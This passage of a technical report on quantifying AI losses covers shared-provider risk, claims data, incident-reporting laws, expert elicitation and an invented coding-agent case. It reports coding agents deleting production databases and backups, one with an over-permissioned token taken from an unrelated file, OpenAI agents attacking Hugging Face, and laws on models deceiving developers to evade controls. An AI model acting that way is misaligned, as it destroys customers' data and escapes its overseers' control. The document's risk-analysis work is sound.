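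Xu and colleagues picked the events partly to cover a wide range of sizes, so those 14 amounts can't be used to estimate the tail of AI losses. Fitting a Pareto tail to the ten largest, with the smallest of the ten as the threshold, gives an index of about 1.03, close to the point at which the average becomes infinite, but this result reflects how the events were selected.

### Many firms, three model providers

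Even a complete loss record would contain less information than its length suggests, because many firms depend on the same models. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of deployments. A defect in one company's model can affect thousands of customers at once.

Suppose an insurer covers 100 firms, each with a 2% chance of a loss in a given year. In one version, the losses are independent. In the other, three providers supply 27 firms each, and the remaining 19 use other models. The 81 firms that use the three providers each have a 1% chance of a loss from their own mistakes, and each provider has a 1% chance of a defect that causes a loss at all 27 of its customers. The other 19 firms still have a 2% chance each.

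| | Independent losses | Shared providers |
|---|---|---|
| Average losses per year | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of ten or more losses in a year | 0.003% | 3% |
| Number of losses not exceeded in 99.9% of years | 7 | 30 |

Every firm faces about the same risk as before, but the insurer needs enough capital for 30 losses instead of 7.

Adding customers does not solve this. Xu and colleagues give a formula for a shock that hits every customer with probability $q$. If the average loss per firm is $\mu_0$ in a normal year and $\mu_1$ in a year with the shock, then

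$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average loss per firm})\;\to\; q(1-q)(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2$$

as the number of firms grows. If all firms used a single provider with a 1% chance of a defect, the share of firms with a loss would have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, however many firms the insurer covered. With 10,000 independent firms it would be 0.14 points.

Shared providers also make it harder to estimate the rate. Ten years of records from the 100 firms contain 1,000 firm-years but only 30 provider-years. There is a 74% chance that no provider has a defect in that time. If none does, the rate estimated from the pooled records would be about 1.2% per firm instead of 2%, and it would look precise because it is based on 1,000 firm-years.

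The example is exaggerated in some respects. Trout and colleagues point out that each provider offers several families of models, which don't all fail in the same way, and that most application developers keep a backup with another provider. A backup helps when a model stops working, but it helps less when the model keeps working and behaves badly, as GPT-4o did after OpenAI's April 2025 update, because the customer first has to notice the problem.

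### A pooled claims database

Trout and colleagues propose that insurers build a shared database of AI incidents from public reports and their customers' private data. Each entry would list the type of system and its underlying model, the kind of harm, the estimated loss, the causes and any technical evidence. It would also record whether the failure happened before or after deployment.

Insurers have shared loss data in other fields. In the Closed Claims Project, insurers and American anaesthetists have pooled malpractice claims and used them to develop safety standards. Deaths under anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though the project was not the only cause. Cyber insurers were slower, and several large ones formed a data-sharing company, CyberAcuView, only in 2021.

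US competition law allows insurers to pool claims data, so the main obstacle is commercial. An insurer with better data than its rivals can set better prices. Trout and colleagues argue that this advantage will be brief in AI, because the data go out of date within months. The data's short life may persuade insurers to share them, but it also makes the database less useful for setting a prior. By the time the database held enough claims to estimate a rate, many of them would involve models no longer in use.

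Claims data would still be much better than news reports for estimating frequency. An insurer knows how many customers it covered, including those that had no loss, so it has at least a rough measure of exposure. Trout and colleagues also want model providers to share usage data with insurers, which would let insurers estimate a loss rate per session or per task.

Severity is harder to estimate because a policy pays only part of a loss. A deductible removes the smallest losses from the data, much as a reporting threshold does at a bank. The policy limit hides the size of the largest losses. Limits for AI cover are now in the tens of millions of dollars, so if an insurer records only what it paid, a $500 million loss may appear as $20 million.

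An analyst who knows which claims reached the limit can correct for it. Suppose a database contains $k$ Pareto losses $X_i$ above a threshold $L$, each capped at a limit $C$, and $m$ of them reached the limit. The estimated tail index is

$$\hat\gamma=\frac{k-m}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\bigl(\min(X_i,C)/L\bigr)}.$$

Without the correction, the numerator would be $k$. If the true index is 1 and the limit is ten times the threshold, about 10% of losses reach the limit. Treating these as ordinary losses gives an index of about 1.11. That index implies an average loss of ten times the threshold, although the true average is infinite.

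Claims data omit losses that the policy excludes, and no formula can correct for the omission. Insurers often exclude widespread failures at the company that supplies the model, because many customers may depend on the same supplier. The database would then lack the events that matter most for estimating the tail. Accepting reports of uninsured losses would capture these events, but Trout and colleagues doubt that developers will volunteer incidents that could damage their reputation. They also cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers conceal damaging information to avoid lawsuits. They therefore want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents.

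### What the laws require

Some governments have begun to do so. The EU's AI Act has separate reporting duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure, and for the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models. The table shows the position in December 2026.

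| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, systemic-risk models | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers and deployers | Providers | Frontier developers | A handful of frontier developers |
| What they report | Serious incidents | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents, as defined in California |
| Who sees the reports | National authorities | EU AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | State authorities |
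| What becomes public | No duty to publish | No duty to publish | No duty to publish individual reports | No duty to publish individual reports |
| Status | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | In force | In force | Starts in 2027 |

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the EU's duties for high-risk systems, but the duty for systemic-risk models remains. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers of these models can comply and calls for monitoring after release. Mengesha and colleagues note that it does not specify how to analyse the resulting data. Ezell and colleagues report that a draft of the code called for the chain of events behind each incident and a root cause analysis. Such detail would help an analyst decide which incidents count as one event.

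The Act's definition of a serious incident nearly always requires that harm has already happened. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) identifies a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. It also describes a gap in rules that require harm, because a developer may see its model help someone with a weapon but have no way to know whether anyone was later hurt.

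California's definition is narrower still. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) lists three kinds of incident that involve harm:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.

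An analysis for the California Assembly describes a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers must report an incident that caused no harm only if a model deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls. The developer must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). Each violation of the law can cost a large developer up to $1 million, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

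At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under this definition, according to Mission Local. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) contrasts the law with a broader bill that the governor had vetoed.

Later that month OpenAI asked the state to amend SB 53 and "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November the Governor of California announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says California still needs to ensure that the government receives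 enough information about serious incidents.

New York originally tied its definition to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but later adopted California's wording. The shared definition makes the two states' counts comparable, but it also means a developer may report one incident to both, so an analyst who added the counts could count that incident twice. Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

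Few other places have reporting rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) recorded 105 findings on serious-incident reporting, 78 of which confirmed that no rule existed. The other 27 included recommendations as well as legal duties.

### Whether the reports could supply a prior

No authority appears to have published a count of the reports it has received under these laws. California will probably be the first. Starting in 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual anonymized, aggregated summary of critical safety incidents. The office must send the summary to the legislature and the governor, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

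The first summary may well report zero incidents. If it covered ten developers for a full year, a count of zero would imply, with 95% confidence, a rate below about 0.3 qualifying incidents per developer per year. Intrusions like the one at Hugging Face do not qualify, so any number of them could have occurred in that year.

A bank can correct for a reporting threshold, but California's is too high for this correction to work. For a purely financial loss, the threshold is in effect about $1 billion. If losses above $1 million have a Pareto tail with $\gamma=1$, one in 1,000 of them exceeds $1 billion. With $\gamma=0.7$ it is about one in 126, and with $\gamma=2$ it is one in a million. A single report could therefore correspond to roughly 100 losses above $1 million or to a million of them, and one report is not enough to determine $\gamma$.

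Aggregation causes a further problem, because the 2007 model uses the differences between firms to set the weight on each firm's own record. A published total of ten incidents in a year from five developers with equal exposure could mean two incidents each or all ten at one developer. If each had two, the counts vary less than chance would predict, so the prior shrinks to a single point and a developer's own record gets no weight. If one developer had all ten, the variance of the counts is 20, of which chance explains 2. The prior then has $\alpha\approx0.22$ and $\beta=9$, and one year of a developer's own data gets 90% of the weight.

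The regulator, however, would know which case it was. It could calculate the industry prior itself, as Lambrigger and colleagues wanted bank regulators to do, and publish $\alpha$ and $\beta$ without naming any company. It would need a lower reporting threshold that includes near misses and the amount of use behind each developer's count, neither of which current rules provide. Large developers already send California a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The state could ask for the number of agent sessions in the same summary.

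## Expert estimates of AI risk as an input

The largest AI failures that people worry about have not happened, so no log, database or claims file can show how often they occur. The 2007 model can use opinions about such events if each opinion is a number with a known margin of error. Two recent projects collected such numbers, one by asking specialists about each part of a cyberattack and the other by asking 272 people about 24 broad risks.

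### Splitting a cyberattack into steps

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) start from a scenario that specifies a type of attacker, target and method. They estimate four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. Multiplying the first three gives the frequency of successful attacks, and the fourth is the severity. The product of all four is the expected yearly damage.

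A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine scenarios. In one, criminals enter a small company through a flaw in a public-facing application, steal its data and encrypt its systems, then demand money to unlock the systems and keep the data private. Each attack's steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of 14 attacker objectives, such as gaining initial access and moving from one machine to another. A scenario includes a step only if failing at it would stop the attack.

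A Bayesian network combines the probabilities of the steps. It is a diagram in which each node is an event with a probability and each arrow shows that one event depends on another. If the attacker needs every step to succeed, the probabilities multiply. If the attacker can try several routes, the attack fails only if every route fails, so two routes with 30% and 20% chances of success give the attack a $1-0.7\times0.8=44\%$ chance of success.

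The baseline figures describe attackers who get no useful help from AI, and they come mostly from crime statistics and past cases. To estimate the effect of AI, the team uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, such as the 40 hacking exercises in Cybench. For each of about five tasks of increasing difficulty, each expert estimates the probability of this step if that task were the hardest an AI model could reliably solve. The estimates form a curve, and the analyst can use any new model's test results to find its probability on the curve.

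As an illustration with invented figures, suppose the attack in the ransomware scenario has five steps with success rates of 30%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 90%, and AI raises the first, third and fourth rates by ten percentage points each.

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 | × 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 40 | 60 | × 1.5 |
| Success per attempt | 9.1% | 16.1% | × 1.8 |
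| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | × 1.1 |
| Expected yearly damage | $36 million | $128 million | × 3.5 |

Each change is modest, but together they more than triple the damage. Errors also multiply. If each of the four figures with AI is right to within a factor of two and the errors are unrelated, the total is right to within a factor of four, or $32 million to $510 million. If the errors all go in the same direction, the range is $8 million to $2 billion. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more criminals may try an attack if it succeeds more often, but they leave out this link between the figures.

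Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of the nine scenarios in two rounds, with a discussion in between. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and they disagreed more when the benchmark task was harder. In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk with the AI systems of the time was higher than the baseline. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

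Benchmarks also become outdated quickly. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, and by the time of the report Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 60%. Once models solve every task, there are no more values to look up on the curve. The experts then have to start again with harder tasks, and one scenario can take each of them up to a month of part-time work.

The team pools opinions differently from the 2007 model. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence in that range. A simulation picks one expert at random, draws every quantity from that person's ranges, calculates the damage and repeats. If half the experts believe the rate is 0.1 and half believe it is 0.9, the result has two peaks. The 2007 model would average them to about 0.5, a rate none of the experts believes, and its distribution would narrow around 0.5 with every expert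 added.

But the simulation gives little information about the worst years. Murray and colleagues note that their ranges describe uncertainty about an average and probably understate the total risk if losses have a heavy tail. They recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

### The survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Most participants worked at universities and other research organisations, and only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company.

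For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause by 2030. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, three of which are shown here.

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| Minor | None, but some injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
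| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

The gap between $10 billion and $100 billion exists because the team raised the threshold for the catastrophic level after a pilot test. The threshold was originally $10 billion, but some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year.

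Experts gave estimates for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no further AI-specific safeguards. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short, so experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

Under business as usual, the panel's average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. The table shows the five risks that experts rated most severe. Experts rated only risks they knew about, so the first column gives the number of people who claimed expertise in each risk. The last two columns are estimates derived from the published 95% intervals.

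| Risk | Experts | Catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | With mitigations | Standard deviation between experts | Implied $\xi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | 27 points | 0.7 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | 29 points | 0.5 |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | 29 points | 0.4 |
| Competition between developers | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | 20 points | 0.7 |
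| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% | 20 points | 0.4 |

The experts still disagreed widely after three rounds. For every risk in the table, the standard deviation between experts is larger than the average. An average of 21.5% with a standard deviation of 27 points means many experts answered in the low single digits and some answered above 50%. Saeri and colleagues report that disagreement was greatest about the most extreme outcomes, and say that the Delphi method reveals such disagreements but does not resolve them.

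### From a spread of opinions to a weight

The 2007 model needs a rate, but these answers are probabilities over five years. If catastrophes arrive at a constant rate $\lambda$ per year, the probability of at least one in five years is $1-e^{-5\lambda}$. A probability of 21.5% corresponds to 0.048 a year, or one in about 21 years. Strictly, the analyst should convert each answer before averaging, and would then have to decide how to treat any answer of 100%, which implies an infinite rate.

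The answers are even harder to use for estimating severity. The catastrophic level begins at $100 billion and extends past $10 trillion, so a 21.5% probability could mean an expected loss of $22 billion or of $2 trillion. The level's thresholds for deaths and financial losses also do not match. Even at $1 million per life, a million deaths would amount to $1 trillion, ten times the financial threshold.

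The precision parameter $\xi$, which sets how much weight an opinion gets in the 2007 formula, is the squared ratio of the average opinion to the standard deviation. For dangerous capabilities, $\xi$ is $(21.5/26.5)^2\approx0.7$, though it would be slightly higher if some of the 120 experts skipped the question. A single opinion therefore carries about as much information as 0.7 observed events, which seems a reasonable weight for a guess about something unprecedented.

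The opinions can get too much weight when the analyst adds them up. Suppose 272 experts with this precision had estimated the rate in the 2007 paper's fifteen-year example, and their average was 0.7 a year, compared with a true rate of 0.6. If their errors are independent, their combined weight is $272\times0.7\approx190$ events. A bank would need more than 300 years to record that many at the true rate.

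But AI experts, like a bank's, probably share some of their errors. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of $\rho$, then $M$ experts are worth

$$M_{\text{eff}}=\frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho=0.3$ this gives $272/82.3\approx3.3$. The 120 experts on dangerous capabilities are also worth about 3.3, and no panel of any size can exceed $1/0.3\approx3.33$.

Correlation also makes the estimate of $\xi$ too high, because an error that all the experts share moves every answer in the same direction and does not add to the spread. With $\rho=0.3$, the spread reflects only 70% of each expert's error variance, so the true $\xi$ is about 0.5. The combined weight of all 272 experts is then about 1.6 events.

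| Years | Events so far | No experts | 272 independent experts | 272 experts, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| 15 | 10 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

If the analyst treats the experts as independent, fifteen years of records do not visibly change the estimate. Once the analyst accounts for the correlation between experts, the estimate responds to the data almost as it would without any expert opinions.

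The same problem affects the 95% intervals in the survey. They show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far it might be from the truth. For dangerous capabilities, the standard error behind the interval is 2.4 points, but the standard error of the panel's estimate of the risk itself would be around 18 points if the experts' errors had a correlation of 0.3. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

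Showing experts each other's answers can inflate $\xi$. If a discussion halves the spread and leaves the average unchanged, the calculated $\xi$ quadruples. Some of that increase may be justified, because people correct misunderstandings and learn from good arguments. But some experts may just have moved towards the majority, and it is impossible to tell from the final answers which happened. Using the spread from the first round would be more cautious.

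To save time, Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds and averaged the answers. The simulated experts expressed less uncertainty than the human ones. Correlated errors are a greater concern with simulated experts. If the errors of five personas from one model have a correlation of 0.9, together they provide only as much information as 1.1 independent experts.

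### When experts have read the data

Expert estimates can draw on the same evidence as the prior, just as they can draw on a bank's own loss record. Murray and colleagues gave their experts base rates, incident reports and similar historical cases before asking for estimates, which presumably improved the answers. But an analyst who also fits the industry prior to those incident reports counts them twice.

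In the fifteen-year example, the industry prior carries the weight of about 3.4 events. Suppose five experts study the industry data and, having nothing to add, all repeat the industry average of 0.5. With $\xi=4$ each, they add the weight of another 20 events in total. The model then gives the industry data seven times the weight they should have.

An analyst could ask for opinions before handing out the reports, but the answers would be less informed. It may be better to ask experts only for what the data lack. Murray and colleagues already separate the baseline from the effect of AI. The baseline could come from the incident record, and the experts could estimate only a ratio, such as a 1.5-fold increase in attempts. The analysis would then count the record only once, unless the experts had also inferred the ratio from it.

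Even separate projects are not fully independent, because some of the same people worked on them. The survey's listed authors include Malcolm Murray, lead author of the cyberattack method, and Cristian Trout, lead author of the insurers' report. Many of the listed authors also served on the survey's panel. An analyst who combined all three as separate sources might count the same person's views more than once.

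### Bias and the case for asking anyway

The model also assumes that experts are right on average. A bank can check this for common events by comparing forecasts with what happened, but for rare events the check would take a very long time. Suppose a panel estimates that some failure happens once in 100 years, and the true rate is once in 1,000 years. The probability of five years without the failure is 95% at the panel's rate and 99.5% at the true rate, so an analyst would learn almost nothing about the panel's accuracy from five uneventful years.

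The survey's estimates for its 24 risks can be tested slightly better together than separately. If the risks were independent and the panel's averages were right, the chance of reaching 2030 without a catastrophe from any of them would be at most about 11%. But Saeri and colleagues point out that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated, which would make five years without a catastrophe more likely and the test weaker.

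The panel's figures may be too high. In earlier long-range studies that Saeri and colleagues cite, subject specialists often gave much higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting. Experts who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may also be more worried than those who don't.

Expert estimates are still worth using despite these problems. Without them the analyst still has to choose a prior, which is also an opinion, held by one person and usually not written down. Experts can also adjust their estimates for new capabilities and safeguards, as bank staff do for new controls. Splitting a scenario into steps shows where experts disagree. Two experts who give very different totals may disagree only about the number of attackers, which they can investigate.

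There is also a little evidence that specialists don't simply accept plausible numbers. Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, along with the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. But this was only one person, and noticing a wrong baseline is easier than predicting the effect of a future AI system.

### Questions with known answers

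*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends structured elicitation with calibration. An expert is calibrated if, for example, events they give a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. To check this, an analyst mixes in questions whose answers are known, or soon will be, and compares the expert's answers with the correct ones.

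Suppose two experts each give 90% ranges for 20 such quantities. The true value falls inside the first expert's range 18 times, as expected, but inside the second's only ten times. If errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, the second expert's errors are about 2.4 times as large as claimed, so the analyst should divide that expert's $\xi$ by about six. If both experts had claimed $\xi=4$, the second's would fall to about 0.7. If the first expert then estimates 0.4 and the second 0.9, the average weighted by $\xi$ is 0.47, compared with 0.65 under equal weights.

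The test questions also help with bias and correlated errors. If an expert's answers are typically 50% too high, the analyst can divide them by 1.5. If two experts tend to be wrong about the same questions in the same direction, the analyst can estimate the correlation from their errors, which is not possible with a single survey question. Twenty questions are enough to detect serious overconfidence but not to rank good experts, since even a perfectly calibrated expert has a 13% chance of scoring 16 or lower.

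Murray and colleagues gave their experts simple calibration exercises and arranged for experienced forecasters to question their reasoning. However, the simulation picked each expert with equal probability, so it gave no extra weight to those who had been more accurate in the past.

Performance weights are only useful if skill on the test questions carries over to the real ones. Someone who is good at predicting next quarter's incident count may be no better than others at judging the risk of a catastrophe. The best test questions therefore closely resemble the scenario being estimated. Murray and colleagues want to register predictions in advance for experiments that compare attackers with and without AI help. One of their models predicts a marked rise in double-extortion attacks per criminal group once AI can solve all of BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software vulnerabilities. Security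 firms should be able to see whether that happens.

### Two estimates of nuclear accidents

Nuclear power is a rare case in which expert estimates of an almost unobserved risk could later be checked against experience. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares two early estimates of the rate of serious accidents. Insurers put it at about one in 400 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. The Rasmussen report, a US government study from 1975, put it at one in 20,000. For a country with 100 reactors, the insurers' rate means an accident every four years on average, and the Rasmussen rate means one every 200 years. A 1992 review found that the insurers had been more accurate.

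The government study built its estimate from the failure probabilities of individual components, much as the cyberattack method builds a total from steps. Such an estimate leaves out any path to an accident that nobody thought of, and is wrong if components assumed to fail independently fail together. Murray and colleagues likewise left out a term for unmodelled routes to success. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how the insurers did their own risk modelling and sent engineers to inspect plants. The insurers also stood to lose money if they set the rate too low.

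One case does not prove that insurers are generally better judges, and the article that reports it argues for compulsory insurance of AI developers. According to Trout and colleagues, serious nuclear incidents also became less frequent after operators began to pool their incident data, so the later record comes from a safer industry than the one the insurers first assessed.

If a regulator had entered both estimates in the 2007 model as expert opinions, the average would have been about one in 780 and $\xi$ about 0.5. With $\xi$ that low, the pair would have counted as weak evidence, and the accident record would quickly have outweighed it. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) argues for estimating both the frequency and the severity of nuclear accidents from past events, as insurers do, partly because such data are less exposed to conflicts of interest. At the insurers' rate, 1,000 reactor-years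 would bring 2.5 accidents on average, against 0.05 at the government's, so the record of a large fleet could distinguish the two rates within a decade or so. Ten frontier developers would take a century to accumulate 1,000 developer-years.

### Borrowing from systems without AI

Analysts can also make up for missing data by starting from a similar process that has a long record. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, calls the result a lookalike distribution. In the paper's example, AI-driven robots replace an older way of picking goods in a warehouse. The analyst knows how the older process performs but has almost no data on the new one.

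Perrier offers two versions. In the simpler one, the analyst assumes that the AI system behaves exactly like its predecessor, refits the distribution as AI data arrive, and changes to another type of distribution if the fit becomes poor. In the other, the analyst expects AI to fail in new and occasionally extreme ways and adds a heavy tail from the beginning:

$$F_{\text{AI}}(x)=(1-\varepsilon)\,F_{\text{old}}(x)+\varepsilon\,F_{\text{tail}}(x).$$

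Here $F$ is the probability that a loss is no larger than $x$, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of failures that come from the new tail.

In the 2007 model, the borrowed distribution would replace the industry data, with a wide prior to allow for the differences between the two systems. This works best for ordinary errors, such as dropping a box, where a robot causes much the same damage as a person.

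The estimate of extreme failures depends on $\varepsilon$, which Perrier leaves to expert judgement until there are data. Suppose an ordinary error costs €1,000 on average, and the new tail is a Pareto distribution above €1 million with $\gamma=1.5$ and therefore an average of €3 million. The average cost of an error is then about €4,000 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, and about €1,300 if it is 0.01%.

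The company would have to collect AI data for a long time to learn whether the old distribution fits. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, there is a 90% chance that the first 100 errors include no extreme loss, in which case the old distribution would appear to fit well. The company would need about 3,000 errors without an extreme loss to rule out an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1% with 95% confidence.

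## A full calculation for one type of coding-agent failure

This section uses an invented case. A developer sells a coding agent that customers run in sessions. Occasionally the agent damages data outside its task, for example by deleting a customer's order records while repairing a login page, and the developer pays to recover the data. The developer wants to estimate the total recovery cost over the next four million sessions, both on average and in a very bad scenario.

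Coding agents account for 67 of the 199 incidents catalogued in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), more than any other type of system. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes three database deletions, including the one at Replit. In February 2026 an agent at DataTalks.Club relied on an outdated file and deleted the live database along with its automatic backups. In April an agent at PocketOS found an access token with overly broad permissions in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume that held the database and its backups.

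All three companies got their data back. Replit's platform could undo the deletion, and the other two databases survived in copies that the hosting companies held. Without a way to recover the data, the same actions would have cost far more. Xu and colleagues note that severity also depends on the customer, since an action that is harmless in a test environment can be catastrophic in a regulated financial workflow. A model of this risk cell therefore needs a wide severity distribution.

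The developer has these inputs:

| Source | Events per million sessions | Cost of one event |
|---|---|---|
| Industry data (the prior) | Gamma distribution, mean 2, shape 1 | Median $50,000, log standard deviation 1 |
| The developer's log | 3 events in 4 million sessions | $12,000, $30,000 and $200,000 |
| One expert | 3, with $\xi=1$ | Median $100,000, log standard deviation 1.5 |

An expert with $\xi=1$ has a typical error of 100%, so this opinion carries about as much information as one event.

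### Frequency

The log alone gives $3/4=0.75$ events per million sessions. The prior has shape 1 and scale 2, which is equivalent to observing one event in half a million sessions. Combining the prior with the log gives $(1+3)/(0.5+4)\approx0.89$ events per million sessions.

To add the expert, the developer uses the frequency formulas of Lambrigger and colleagues:

$$\nu=1-1-1+3=2,\qquad \omega=4+0.5=4.5,\qquad \phi=1\times3=3.$$

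These give $z=2\sqrt{4.5\times3}\approx7.35$ and

$$E[\lambda]=\frac{7.35}{2\times4.5}\cdot\frac{K_4(7.35)}{K_3(7.35)}\approx0.816\times1.546\approx1.26.$$

The 95% range is roughly 0.6 to 2.3. Including the expert's opinion raises the estimate from 0.89 to 1.26. Very little of that increase comes from the formula's upward bias, because an expert opinion of 0.89 would have raised the estimate only to 0.93.

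Suppose the public records used to set the prior included only one event in ten. The prior mean should then have been 20 instead of 2, and the combined estimate would be 1.36, just 8% higher than before.

The correction matters so little because the prior enters $\omega$ only through $1/\beta$, the prior's weight in millions of sessions. A prior with shape 1 and a mean of 20 counts as 0.05 million sessions instead of 0.5 million. That lowers $\omega$ from 4.5 to 4.05 and leaves $\nu$ and $\phi$ unchanged. In both cases the four million sessions in the log make up most of $\omega$.

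This protection depends on a vague prior. If the industry data counted as ten events instead of one (a prior shape of 10), the same correction would raise the estimate from 1.6 to 2.9.

It also depends on a log that still applies. If the developer switches to a new AI model, the old sessions may not predict its behaviour. Without the log, $\omega$ is just $1/\beta$, so it falls tenfold when the prior mean rises from 2 to 20. The estimate from prior and expert is 2.9 with the original prior and 11.9 with the corrected one. The expert's figure of 3 does little to lower the estimate because, under the statistical model's assumptions, an opinion is strong evidence against much lower rates but weak evidence against much higher ones.

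So a tenfold error in the public records has little effect on the estimate when the developer has a relevant log, but a large effect just after a new release.

### A prior on the reporting probability

The calculation so far assumes that the log is complete. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (Shaffer and Voicu, 2026) describes how that assumption can fail in computer security. If a control stops 70% of attacks and doesn't detect the other 30%, it will appear from its own log to stop nearly all of them. The paper suggests staging attacks and counting how many the control catches.

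The developer can do the same by staging 20 cases of data damage in dummy accounts. Suppose the log flags 12 of them. If every value of the detection probability $q$ was equally plausible beforehand, $q$ now has a beta distribution with parameters 13 and 9 and a mean of 59%. An unflagged event can still cost the developer money, for instance if the support team compensates the customer without tracing the damage to the agent.

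Let $N$ be the number of logged events, $V$ the number of sessions in millions and $\delta$ the weight on the log, which is 1 for now. The extended model is

$$\pi(\lambda,q)\;\propto\;\lambda^{\alpha-1-M\xi+\delta N}\,e^{-\lambda(1/\beta+q\,\delta V)-\phi/\lambda}\;q^{12+\delta N}(1-q)^{8}.$$

For any fixed $q$, this is the same distribution of $\lambda$ as before, with $q\,\delta V$ in place of $V$. A log that records 59% of the events in four million sessions is about as informative as a complete log of 2.4 million sessions. Averaging over $q$ raises the estimate from 1.26 to 1.80.

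The log provides almost no information about $q$. The mean of $q$ was 59% from the staged cases and is 57% after the calculation. Researchers who study under-reporting therefore use outside information. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) describes the standard combination of a gamma prior for the true rate and a beta prior for the reporting probability. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (2024) uses informative priors for both, based on outside evidence.

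*A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) offers another way to separate the two, which is to include some counts that are known to be complete. In the invented case, a complete log kept by the developer could supply those counts. Suppose the developer starts by thinking it equally likely that public records include 10%, 30% or 100% of events. Without the log, the estimated rate is 6.7. With the log, it is 1.29, and the probability that the public records are complete rises from 33% to about 60%, because the developer's own rate is close to the recorded industry rate. But this developer may be safer than the average firm, so one log is weak evidence about the public records.

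The prior on $q$ corrects a frequency estimate that is too low and too certain, but it doesn't correct the severity estimate. If the log misses mostly small events, multiplying the corrected frequency by the average logged loss overstates the total loss. The usual corrections assume that missing and recorded losses have the same distribution, so *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (Shevchenko, 2009) advises "extreme caution" when a large share of the losses is missing.

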